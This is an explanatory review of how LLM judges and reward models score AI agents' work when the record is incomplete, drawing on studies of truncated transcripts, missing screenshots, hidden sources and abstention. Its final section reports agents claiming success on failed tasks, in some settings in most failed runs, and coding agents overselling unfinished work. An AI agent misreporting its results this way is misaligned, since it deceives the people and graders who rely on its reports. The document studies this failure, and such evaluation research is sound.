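| Gemma-4-31B | 49% | About 15% |

The same judge, with the same kind of view, overstated the weakest agent's success rate by about 22 points and understated the other two agents' rates by about 30 and 34 points. It ranked the weakest agent first. With a stricter prompt for the agents, the judge again scored the weakest one too high and the other two too low.

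An incomplete record can also make a capable judge more lenient than no record at all. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of them outdated. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new document. In one condition they also saw a line from a register of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from the register, so the line wrongly described the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 without the register and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for these three models, but also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. The test concerned citations rather than agents'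 actions, but a tool log with a missing entry could mislead a judge in a similar way.

Hiding results can also make frontier models reject everything. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had models review planned actions before an agent carried them out. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to review eight retail actions at once without the intermediate results, they rejected every plan, good or bad.

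Full transcripts do not guarantee good judgement either. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a Gemini-3-Flash judge received every tool call and the source code of the official grader, which combines fixed rules with model judgements. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the official grader had caught. When it was also given the system's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two new false alarms. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on faults planted in the work of research agents, and even the best overall scores were only 45.7% for faults in reasoning and 54.5% for faults in tool use. The perfect score on Mohammadi's support desk is partly due to the short procedure, which the judge could check line by line.

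## Does cutting the record short raise the score?

Cutting the record short does not reliably raise the score. In the clearest comparison, judges passed fewer runs when they saw only the last screenshot than when they saw nearly every screenshot, because they rejected more of the successful runs. In other experiments, the score rises or falls depending on the model, the prompt and which part of the record is missing. In theory, a reward model can give an unfinished answer any score, and the available measurements could not detect a general rise.

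### One screenshot or forty-eight

The clearest comparison comes from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. It introduces MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs in which four agents operated 59 Android apps. Two to four of nine graduate students independently labelled each run, and they labelled 53% of the runs as successes. The researchers wrote a simple judging prompt that presents the task and the agent's steps in order, with up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Only 12 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge saw every screenshot from nearly all the runs. The researchers also ran the prompt with only the final screenshot.

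Accuracy fell for all four models that the researchers tested both ways, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. To see which way the extra errors went, one needs precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded. *Recall* here means the share of successful runs that the judge passed. (In the tests with planted faults, recall meant the share of faults that the judge caught, so a high figure there was a sign of strictness. Here it is closer to a sign of leniency.) From the two figures and the true success rate, one can work out both kinds of error and the overall pass rate:

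| Model acting as judge | Successful runs rejected, 48 screenshots → 1 | Failed runs accepted, 48 → 1 | Pass rate, 48 → 1 (true rate 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5% → 18% | 14% → 14% | 57% → 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% → 12% | 15% → 17% | 58% → 55% |
| GLM-4.6V | 7% → 12% | 24% → 23% | 61% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% → 20% | 14% → 19% | 52% → 51% |

All four judges rejected more good work when they saw less. With GPT-5-mini, false fails rose from about 24 to about 88, while false passes went from 62 to 63. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear increase in false passes, and its pass rate still fell slightly because its false fails increased more.

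All four judges got worse at telling successes from failures when they saw a single screenshot instead of nearly the full record, with discrimination falling by 4 to 13 points. The average pass rates alone would be misleading, because three of the judges overstated the success rate with nearly the full record, and their pass rates moved closer to the true rate with a single screenshot.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from going down to a single screenshot. GPT-5-mini reached 83.8% accuracy with one, 87.3% with three (at full resolution), 89.6% with eight and 90.8% with 48. The test with eight was meant as a stress test, and 62% of the runs lost some of their screenshots. When the researchers chose the eight around informative moments, such as typing or switching apps, instead of spacing them evenly, accuracy was 89.3%. The two methods led to different verdicts on only 57 of the 931 runs,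 and each was right on about half of those. When the same judge graded 100 runs three times, 6 verdicts changed, so the difference between the methods is roughly what chance would produce. The researchers report only accuracy for these intermediate tests, so the extra errors could be false passes or false fails.

Allowing more screenshots can also lower accuracy if each one becomes harder to read. The researchers allowed up to 192 screenshots at a quarter of the previous resolution, keeping the total number of pixels constant, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to 86.7%. Almost no runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the lower resolution must explain most of the drop.

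### The prompt can matter more than the missing screenshots

The same study ran six judging methods, which differed in view and prompt, on five models. Pass rates can again be calculated for all 30 combinations. The most generous was a Qwen model that received every screenshot, which passed about 71% of the runs when the true rate was 53%. The least generous was GPT-5-mini with only the last screenshot and a text description of the elements on it, which passed about 36%. At these two extremes, the inflated score went with the fuller view.

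The two combinations differ in more than the view. GPT-5-mini passed 50% of the runs when the researchers gave it the same last screenshot with their own simple prompt. In that prompt, they reminded the judge that an agent may complete a task before the final step, and asked it to be neither too strict nor too lenient. The two last-screenshot methods differ by 14 points, about twice the effect of removing the earlier screenshots. Some of that difference may come from the text description, but a designer who wants to know whether a short record will inflate scores has to test the actual prompt.

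A written account of the steps can partly replace missing screenshots. One of the six methods gives the judge the last screenshot, a list of the elements on the screen and a step-by-step summary of the run. With Gemini, GLM and Claude as judges, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the simple prompt with 48 screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, its accuracy was 8 points lower, and the judge rejected a quarter of the successful runs.

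### Why the last screen misleads

Judges that see less reject more good work partly because the proof of success is often in the middle of a run. In one task, an agent had to create a folder called "Agent_created" inside a phone's DCIM folder. It did so and then went to a different location, which is what the last screenshot shows, so the judges failed the run. The study calls this mistake *last-frame anchoring*.

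To find out what kinds of error were most stubborn, the researchers took the five methods they had adapted from earlier work and looked for runs that at least four of the five got wrong. They did this for two models:

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that at least four methods got wrong | 48 | 78 |
| False fails among them | 30 | 7 |
| False passes among them | 18 | 71 |
| Cases of last-frame anchoring | 12 | 1 |

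Last-frame anchoring was the most common cause of GPT-5-mini's stubborn errors, but missing evidence doesn't fully explain it. Two of the five methods show the judge no screenshot except the last, while the other three include earlier steps as images or text. Since at least four methods were wrong in each of the 12 cases, the judge made the mistake with at least two of the three methods that include earlier steps.

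Another seven of GPT-5-mini's false fails involved changes that never appeared on any screen. For example, an agent added several songs to a playing queue through a pop-up menu but never opened the queue. A longer record would not have shown whether the change was made, and the judge denied credit.

Qwen was mainly too generous, whereas the other model was mainly too harsh. In 27 of its 71 false passes, Qwen overlooked a condition in the task, such as the word "nearest" in a request to find the nearest parking lot. In another 27 it accepted work that was only partly complete, and in 17 it accepted a screen that merely resembled the right one. The models differed in this way even though they judged the same runs by the same methods and with the same view of each run. Only 22 runs appear on both models' error lists.

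This makes it risky to apply a finding about one judge to another. A team that switched from GPT-5-mini to Qwen might see its pass rate jump and attribute the increase to how it trims its records, when the change of model alone would explain it.

### Longer runs on the web

Phone tasks are short compared with what web agents do. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, often produced more than 100 screenshots per run in tests by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*. The tests covered six agents and 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled each run, and the study measured how often automatic judges agreed with them. One judge saw the last screenshot and a list of the agent's actions. Another saw all the screenshots and the agent's closing reply. Five of the agents supplied such a reply, so the two judges are comparable on those five:

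| What the judge saw | Five agents: GPT-4o / o4-mini as judge | Operator only: GPT-4o / o4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and actions | 78% / 79% | 72% / 73% |
| All screenshots and closing reply | 74% / 79% | 77% / 78% |

Across the five agents, seeing every screenshot gave no advantage. For Operator, whose runs were very long, it raised agreement by 5 points. Xue and colleagues' explanation for both results is that a judge that sees only the last screen misses important intermediate steps, but a judge that receives every screenshot of a long run has too much to process. Agreement fell for both judges as Operator's runs got longer. A judge that first picked out the key screenshots did better than either, with 84% and 86% agreement across all six agents.

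This comparison can't show whether a shortened record raises or lowers the score, because it reports only agreement for these judges and the two views differ in more than the number of screenshots. Xue and colleagues attribute many of the false passes by the judge that saw everything to false statements in the agents' closing replies. Those statements may have offset whatever the judge gained from the extra images.

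The study supports the suspicion that failed runs tend to be longer, so a length limit cuts their records short more often. For three of the agents, including Operator, failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones. A judge that didn't account for this would score runs too high when their records were too long to fit, even if it used all the other evidence it saw perfectly.

### Screenshots, page text or both

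Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, varied the view more cleanly. They collected 1,302 runs by web agents, had experts label them, and tested GPT-4o mini as a judge with different versions of the final web page. The judge received the page as a screenshot, as text (a structured list of what is on the page), as both or not at all. With neither version, it had to rely on the rest of the record, such as the agent's reasoning and actions. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of runs that the judge passed for every real success:

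| What the judge saw of the final page | Precision | Recall | Runs passed per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 122 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 121 |
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 132 |

Every version of this judge inflated the success rate, but the effect of removing evidence depended on which part was removed. Removing the screenshot from the fullest view raised the number of passes from 132 to 140, while removing the page text instead lowered it to 121. The judge given nothing from the final page inflated the rate no more than the judge given only the screenshot, and less than the two judges given page text.

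One of the study's examples shows how a missing screenshot can produce a false pass. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot couldn't check that claim against the page layout, and it passed the run.

These figures, which come from one small model, are weak evidence for Lù and colleagues' conclusion that extra information distracts the judge. They say the judge did worse with both versions of the page than with the screenshot alone, which is true of precision (2.4 points lower). But recall was 3.4 points higher, and F1, which combines the two, was practically the same (70.6 against 70.8).

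The difference between page text and screenshots is also only partly consistent across models. Lù and colleagues ran four models with either the text or the screenshot, and all four had higher recall with the text. Only GPT-4o mini was clearly more precise with the screenshot. The difference in precision was less than a point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen model, and GPT-4o was slightly more precise with the text. On this evidence, page text makes judges more likely to pass a run, but it's less certain that screenshots make them better at rejecting failures.

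The direction of the error also changed with the type of task. GPT-4o judged runs on two benchmarks with the same kind of view, which included page text. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of common websites, it overestimated one agent's success rate, giving 52.6% when experts gave 33.3%. On WorkArena++, which has complex office tasks, it underestimated another agent's rate, giving 11.5% when experts gave 18.4%.

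### A shortened record or an unfinished piece of work?

The most direct test would be to score a complete agent run, delete its second half and score it again. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) comes close. It lists nine ways to damage an agent's run, including cutting it off at the midpoint, but reports no results for any of them. Its experiments used written answers in four languages, and a small Qwen model picked the better of two versions. One kind of damage was to drop an answer's last sentences, but the accuracy figures do not separate it from the other kinds. A choice between two answers also would not show what score either one would get.

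The proposed test also leaves unclear whether the halved run represents an agent that stopped early or a finished run with part of its record removed. KC counts the judge as correct if it prefers the complete run to the halved one, which makes sense only if the agent stopped early.

A study of an AI coach for dental hygiene students shows what happens when the work itself runs into a limit. In DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, small models wrote feedback on students' decisions, and five judges scored the feedback from 0 to 1 on several criteria. Thirty-five answers hit the maximum length and broke off. The study compared them with 365 answers that did not. These are some of the average scores:

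| Judge | Completeness: cut off / other | Correctness: cut off / other | Following instructions: cut off / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.99 |

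The judges lowered most of the scores, and all five marked the answers down for not following instructions. Oddly, GPT-6.1 Sol rated the cut-off answers slightly higher for completeness, 0.807 against 0.781. DeShong and colleagues treat this as a failure of the judge on that criterion, but the difference is very small to draw a conclusion from. Scores moved in steps of 0.25, so the difference would have disappeared if four of the 35 answers had scored one step lower.

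The judge may have been right. In nearly all of these answers, the model had finished its feedback and then kept going with repeated, irrelevant or invented text until it reached the limit. The limit mostly cut off junk, and the useful part could well have covered all the important points. The extra text would also explain the low marks for instructions and relevance. The test shows that judges penalise rambling answers, some of them heavily, but it provides little evidence of how they treat an answer whose important second half is missing.

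### Why a reward model can give half an answer any score

A prompted judge can at least detect that a record stops abruptly and take that into account if its instructions say how. A reward model outputs only a number, whose meaning depends on its training examples. If those examples were all complete answers, training may not have determined what an incomplete one should score.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove a precise version of this. They consider reward models that learn from human choices between two complete answers. Training makes the following quantity, called the Bradley-Terry loss, as small as possible on average:

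loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. If the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so training to reduce the loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

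The theorem states that a reward model trained this way may assign any value to a partial answer, because partial answers don't appear in the loss. Suppose the model gives the first halves of the two answers above scores of 0 and 0, or 50 and 50, or −7 and 20. As long as the complete answers score 3 and 1, the loss is 0.13 in every case, so training doesn't favor any of these models over the others. Rashid and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero to every partial answer and the full score only at the last token, which would make it useless for judging unfinished work even though it met its training objective perfectly.

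The same reasoning applies to a reward model trained only on complete runs with success labels. If a designer later shortens the transcripts to save money, the model has to score a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

The theorem describes what training permits but doesn't predict what a particular model will do. A real network uses the same parameters for half an answer as for a whole one, and half an answer may look much like a short but complete one. Its scores for partial answers will probably follow some pattern, but nothing in the theorem implies that they will be too high rather than too low.

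Rashid and colleagues also show how to give partial scores a meaning. They train the reward model on beginnings of answers, and label each beginning according to whether the complete answer won or lost its comparison. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores then satisfy

σ(r_first − r_second) = P(first complete answer wins, given the two beginnings).

The model thus learns how the finished answers are likely to compare, given only the incomplete evidence it is given. When a grader scores a single answer instead of comparing answers, the equivalent is the score that the incomplete evidence justifies.

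One experiment used systems that choose each word with the help of a reward model, which therefore has to score unfinished text. The systems summarised Reddit posts, and a separate reward model scored the finished summaries. The average score was 1.57 when the guiding model had been trained only on complete texts, and 2.06 when it had been trained on partial texts and the method of choosing words was the same. On a dialogue task, both systems averaged −0.97, so training only on complete texts evidently does more damage in some settings than in others.

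### How well partial scores track final ones

Existing reward models' scores for very short beginnings of answers seem to carry a little information about which answer people prefer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of chatbot answers with a known human preference, cut both answers to the same length, and checked whether the beginning of the preferred one scored higher. It did in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and in 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

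No grader could reach 100% on this test, because two answers may open with the same polite phrase and go wrong only later. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the same beginnings, as a stand-in for human readers. At first, their choices matched the final preference even less often than the reward models' did, in under 45% of pairs after 5 tokens and under 65% after 50. The reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 more than 65% of the time at every length. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how little the first few words can reveal, and less of it from the reward models.

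The study also found that the gap between the scores of good and bad answers grew as the reward model saw more of each answer. One model with 13 billion parameters reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while a smaller one needed about 35. Showing a reward model less of an answer therefore brings the scores of good and bad work closer together, as one would hope when a grader has less evidence.

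Neither measurement can show whether partial answers score too high. If a reward model added 5 points to every answer that broke off after 50 tokens, the preferred beginning would win as often as before, and the gap between the two scores would stay the same. Detecting such a shift would require scoring the same answers both whole and cut, then comparing the averages.

Such a shift cancels out if every answer in a comparison is cut off at the same point, but it matters when cut records are compared with complete ones. If a system picks the best of ten runs, and three of them were too long for the reward model to read in full, a bonus for incomplete records would favour those three. Long runs fail more often, at least among the web agents that Xue and colleagues studied, so the bonus would favour runs that are more likely to have failed.

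## Are graders lenient or harsh when a claim cannot be checked?

Graders are often harsh when they cannot check a claim. Judges that check a text without seeing the document it was based on reject a great deal of correct work, which is the strongest evidence against a general tendency to inflate scores. Other judges are allowed to answer "not enough information" but sometimes give a definite verdict anyway. In the one experiment that shows which way they lean, they chose "refuted" more often than "supported".

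### Rejecting correct text

In the house extension case, a judge that couldn't see the source seemed lenient, clearing an answer that contradicted it. The same study also found many false alarms. Kumar and colleagues gave each judge the same text and prompt twice, once with the source and once without. One set had 300 answers from systems that look up passages before they write. People had marked the errors, and 50 of the answers had none. The judges had to quote whatever was wrong. Without the passages, the three judges quoted 73% to 80% of the text of the error-free answers as wrong. With the passages, they still quoted 25% to 57%.

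Paying more for the judge did not help here either. Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 score of 0.22 without the passages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three judges, scored 0.34 with them.

On three other datasets, one can work out both kinds of error and the pass rate from the reported figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge each time:

| Task | What the judge saw | Correct items rejected | Faulty items accepted | Pass rate (true rate) |
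|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in news summaries | Summary only | 80% | 7% | 13% (49%) |
| | Also the article | 31% | 16% | 42% (49%) |
| Claims about a document | Claim only | 43% | 42% | 50% (50%) |
| | Also the document | 15% | 26% | 56% (50%) |
| Short factual answers | Question and answer | 54% | 17% | 32% (50%) |
| | Also the relevant facts | 15% | 15% | 50% (50%) |

When the judge could not see the news article, it passed only 13% of the summary sentences, although 49% were correct. It caught slightly more of the errors than it did with the article, but only because it rejected so many sentences.

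Without the document, the judge was wrong on more than 40% of the supported claims and more than 40% of the unsupported ones, but the two kinds of error cancelled out, so its average was almost exactly right. With the document, its verdicts were much more accurate, but its average was slightly too high. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the document made the judge less accurate.

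In none of the three tasks did hiding the source raise the pass rate.

### How much of the harshness comes from the design?

Some of the harshness certainly comes from the prompt. For the looked-up answers and the news summaries, the prompt listed types of defect and asked the judge to report any it found. This encourages complaints, which may be why the judges quoted so much correct text as defective even when they had the source.

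Kumar and colleagues also ran Gemini three times on each news summary and counted a defect if any run reported it. If the runs were independent, a judge that flagged 42% of correct sentences in each run would flag about 80% (1 − 0.58³) in at least one. Runs of the same model with little randomness tend to agree, so the real effect must be smaller. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting adds more false alarms when the source is missing, but they did not measure how many.

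For the claims and the short answers, the judge gave a label instead of a list of defects, and the majority label from three runs was final. Without the source, it still rejected 43% of the correct claims and 54% of the correct short answers. A gentler design would therefore probably lower the 80% figure, but judges would still reject a lot of correct work.

There are other reasons for caution. All three researchers work at a company, Hosho. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed. They wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81, of which 32 met the thresholds they had set. The basic contrast between judges with and without the source did hold up across several datasets and judges. The news-summary figures also rely on a small language model to match each complaint to a sentence, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

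### What tips the same judge one way or the other

Kumar and colleagues also changed the task or the prompt while the true source stayed hidden. This moved the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both directions:

| Change, with the true source still missing | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers: show the question as well as the answer | 22% → 17% | 20% → 54% of correct answers |
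| Short answers with the question: restate the source before judging | 17% → 35% | 54% → 43% of correct answers |
| Looked-up answers: check whether the text contradicts itself | 35% → 70% | 12.4 → 4.3 per error-free answer |
| Looked-up answers: supply a source that belongs to another answer | 39% → 24% | 12.4 → 20.9 per error-free answer |

The question contains no evidence about whether an answer is right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark down any that differed. That fits the warning in *Agent-as-a-Judge* about prior beliefs. But the two prompts also differed in wording. And showing the question hardly changed the number of false alarms on the looked-up answers, so it doesn't have this effect in general.

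The check for self-contradiction had the opposite effect. An answer can contradict its source and still be consistent with itself, so a judge that looks only for internal inconsistencies will pass it. In the kettle case, the agent's reply doesn't contradict itself. Given the same evidence, a judge is more likely to pass the reply if told to check whether it is coherent, and more likely to fail it if told to require proof of every step.

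Asking the judge to restate a source it had never seen also made it more lenient. Kumar and colleagues think the judge may have invented a version of the source and then found that the answer agreed with that version.

Irrelevant evidence made the judge harsher than no evidence did. A correct summary written by a person, which many evaluation teams keep as a reference answer, also made it harsher. The judge rejected 70% of the correct sentences when it saw this summary beside the article, and 31% when it saw the article alone. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated any fact missing from the reference as unsupported. A reference helped when each question had only one correct answer, and the judge then rejected 4% of correct answers.

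The incomplete register in the experiment by Shah and colleagues had the opposite effect because it seemed to confirm the outdated citations, while the reference summary just didn't mention some of the correct facts. Incomplete evidence can therefore make a judge lenient or harsh, depending partly on whether it seems to confirm the work or only fails to support it.

These false alarms can lower a score, and in a separate experiment in the same study, systems that revised their work in response to such complaints often made it worse.

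### Judges that may answer "not enough information"

A judge that can only pass or fail the work has to guess when the evidence is missing. Fact-checking judges usually have another option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models a claim and some evidence and let them answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". For some claims, the dataset's own label was "not enough information". The models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for this share of them:

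| Judge | 35 real-world claims | 50 claims based on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 44% |

The judges therefore declined to give a definite verdict most of the time, but they gave one often enough to matter. The sample of claims is small, and the labels are open to dispute. Two people who independently relabelled 20 of the claims in the wider study agreed on only 10.

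Detailed instructions can make judges much less likely to take a side when evidence conflicts. Xu's prompt included a detailed explanation of when to answer "conflicting", three examples, and an instruction not to turn a mixed case into a refutation. With this prompt, the four judges took a side on 21% to 48% of claims with conflicting evidence, compared with 59% to 64% when the prompt only described the four options. This test concerned conflicting evidence, so better instructions might help less when evidence is missing.

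Xu also asked each judge, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. The judges rarely said yes when the evidence was insufficient. Xu concludes that they could tell insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence and took a side anyway. That conclusion is slightly too strong for the insufficient cases, because a judge that mistook weak evidence for solid support would also have answered no.

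*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested two AI judges that, when given the wrong evidence, refuted more claims than they supported. The researchers replaced the evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. The smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, refuting 32 and supporting 11. A larger judge from the same family, with 27 billion parameters, gave a definite verdict on 21, refuting 14 and supporting 7. The set contained equal numbers of true and false claims (105 each), so these verdicts leaned towards rejection.

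These verdicts matched the correct label in 27 of the 43 cases and 17 of the 21, perhaps because the model had learned the answer in training or a passage happened to be relevant. But irrelevant passages can also lead to absurd verdicts. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the replacement evidence included a passage about a prank website called React 365. The two single judges gave no verdict, but a more elaborate procedure, in which some models proposed evidence and another audited it, used that passage to label the claim refuted.

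The larger judge was more cautious even when it had the right evidence. It answered "not enough information" for 59 of the 105 true claims. One of these claims named two men sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The small judge accepted the claim, but the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger judge was arguably following its instructions more closely.

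The larger judge was more cautious but no better at recognising when evidence was missing. It gave definite verdicts on 49% of claims with the right evidence and 7% without it, a gap of 42 points. The small judge did so on 68% and 14%, a gap of 53 points. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), which tests medical judgements on incomplete information, also found that models and prompts that led to fewer premature judgements led to more needless abstentions, although premature judgements were more common.

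Related research suggests that models are overconfident when they answer questions or investigate causes. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a collection that includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of them mathematics problems with the necessary facts deleted. Larger models were hardly any better at declining to answer. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, and sometimes gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt helped. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated accidents and other failures. It gave a definite cause in 17 of 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined,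 and 91% of its answers presented as fact something the evidence only suggested.

None of these tests shows that a model will be generous as a grader. A model that reaches conclusions too readily will fail correct work if it tends to conclude that the work is wrong. Whether a reward model is lenient or harsh can depend on its training examples. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes pairs of answers to legal questions. The preferred answer uses the key passage when it is present. If the researchers have removed the passage, the preferred answer is the one that admits the evidence is insufficient, however fluent the other is.

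### Related evidence, fixed rules and the final score

Judges abstain more reliably when they have no evidence than when they have related but insufficient evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested 65 claims about Wikipedia topics whose correct verdict was "not enough information". When the system searched a small collection of passages, it got one wrong out of the 39 claims for which the collection had nothing on the subject, and 15 wrong out of the 26 for which it had sentences about a closely related claim. When the system could search all of Wikipedia, its total fell from 49 correct to 14, nearly always because the judge gave a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may have rested on good evidence that the people who labelled the claims had missed.

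A shortened transcript is more like the related sentences than the empty collection. It may contain the right customer, the right order and a successful payment, and lack only the step that matters. If graders of agents behave like these fact-checkers, they will be less likely to abstain on such a transcript than on a closing message alone, although neither gives them enough evidence to decide.

The same study shows that a system's caution may not come from its judge. On 33 claims with a clear answer, the final verdict was "not enough information" even though the judge had all the annotated evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of them. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, but a fixed rule replaced it, which the final verdicts alone don't show. One rule requires an extra review of any claim that reports what somebody said, and it identifies these claims by certain words. It treated the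 noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of speech, and the review then threw out a correct verdict.

How the designer scores abstentions can matter more than whether the judge itself leans lenient or harsh. When the small Qwen judge had only passages written for other claims, it called 11 of the 300 claims supported and 32 refuted, and abstained on 257. In fact, 35% of the claims were supported.

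| How the designer treats an abstention | Resulting pass rate |
|---|---|
| As a fail | 4% |
| As a pass | 89% |
| Leaves it out | 26% |

Even if the judge had called all 43 decided claims supported, treating abstentions as fails would have given a pass rate of only 14%.

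## How much credit does an agent's own account of its work earn?

Graders often give an agent's own account more credit than it deserves, and this is the most likely way for missing evidence to inflate a score. Agents often report success after failing, and the reverse is rare. If the grader can't see the environment state, the agent's message may be its only evidence of the outcome.

### Claims that the records contradict

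A *false success* is an agent's claim to have completed a task when the environment state shows it did not. The careless kettle refund is not one, because the agent did pay the money. The same reply would have been a false success if the bank had rejected the payment after the tool accepted it.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens. The larger of two collections has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Models from eight families played the agent, and a program compared the final state with the one the task required. The agents failed 1,730 runs.

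To find the false successes, Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that signal completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that signal failure or a handover ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). Messages with only completion phrases counted as false successes, and those with only failure phrases counted as honest failures. All others counted as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the failed runs matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

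| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The labels show that the agent claimed something and that the run failed, but not whether the claim was false. A reply that truthfully reports a refund would count as a false success if the agent had overlooked the customer's second request. This makes little difference for a grader, since a true claim or a false one could lead it to pass a failed run.

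In the telecoms setting, the simulated customer could also act on the system and check its state. That may be why false success almost disappeared there, but Advani doesn't claim to have shown this, because only one setting worked this way and it produced only 15 cases.

The smaller collection doesn't require interpreting phrases, because each agent ends by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. It comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and so on. Advani kept the two agent designs that sometimes record "fail", and left out runs that stopped without recording anything. That left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). It had recorded a failure in the other 454. No successful run was recorded as a failure, so every false report was a false claim of success.

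The AppWorld agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o. In the tau2-bench results, which cover newer models, false success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it replies, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that the action must have worked instead of checking. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that more recent coding agents still oversell unfinished work.

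### What a claim of success is worth

We can use these counts to calculate how much credit a claim deserves and how large a grader's error would be if it accepted every claim. The table's tau2-bench figures are based on the assumption that every successful agent reported its success. Its AppWorld figures cover the runs in which the agent recorded a result.

| Setting | Claims that were true | True success rate | Success rate if the grader believes every claim |
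|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 89% | 78% | 88% |
| Retail | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Telecoms | Over 99% | 89% | 89% |
| AppWorld (two agent designs) | 29% | 24% | 82% |

A grader that believed the agents would inflate the score by about 10 points on the airline and retail tasks, less than half a point on the telecom tasks and 58 points on AppWorld. The right amount of credit for "done" therefore ranges from 0.29 to nearly 1, and a grader can't tell from the word alone how much to give.

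### How well judges spot false successes

A judge that sees more than the agent's claim of success might detect when that claim is false. Advani tested five models as judges on about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence rating, and a formula combined them into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

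The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means that the judge tends to give true successes the higher suspicion scores. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it measures discrimination and cannot reveal inflation. A judge that gives every run the same verdict with equal confidence gets 0.5, whether that verdict is pass or fail.

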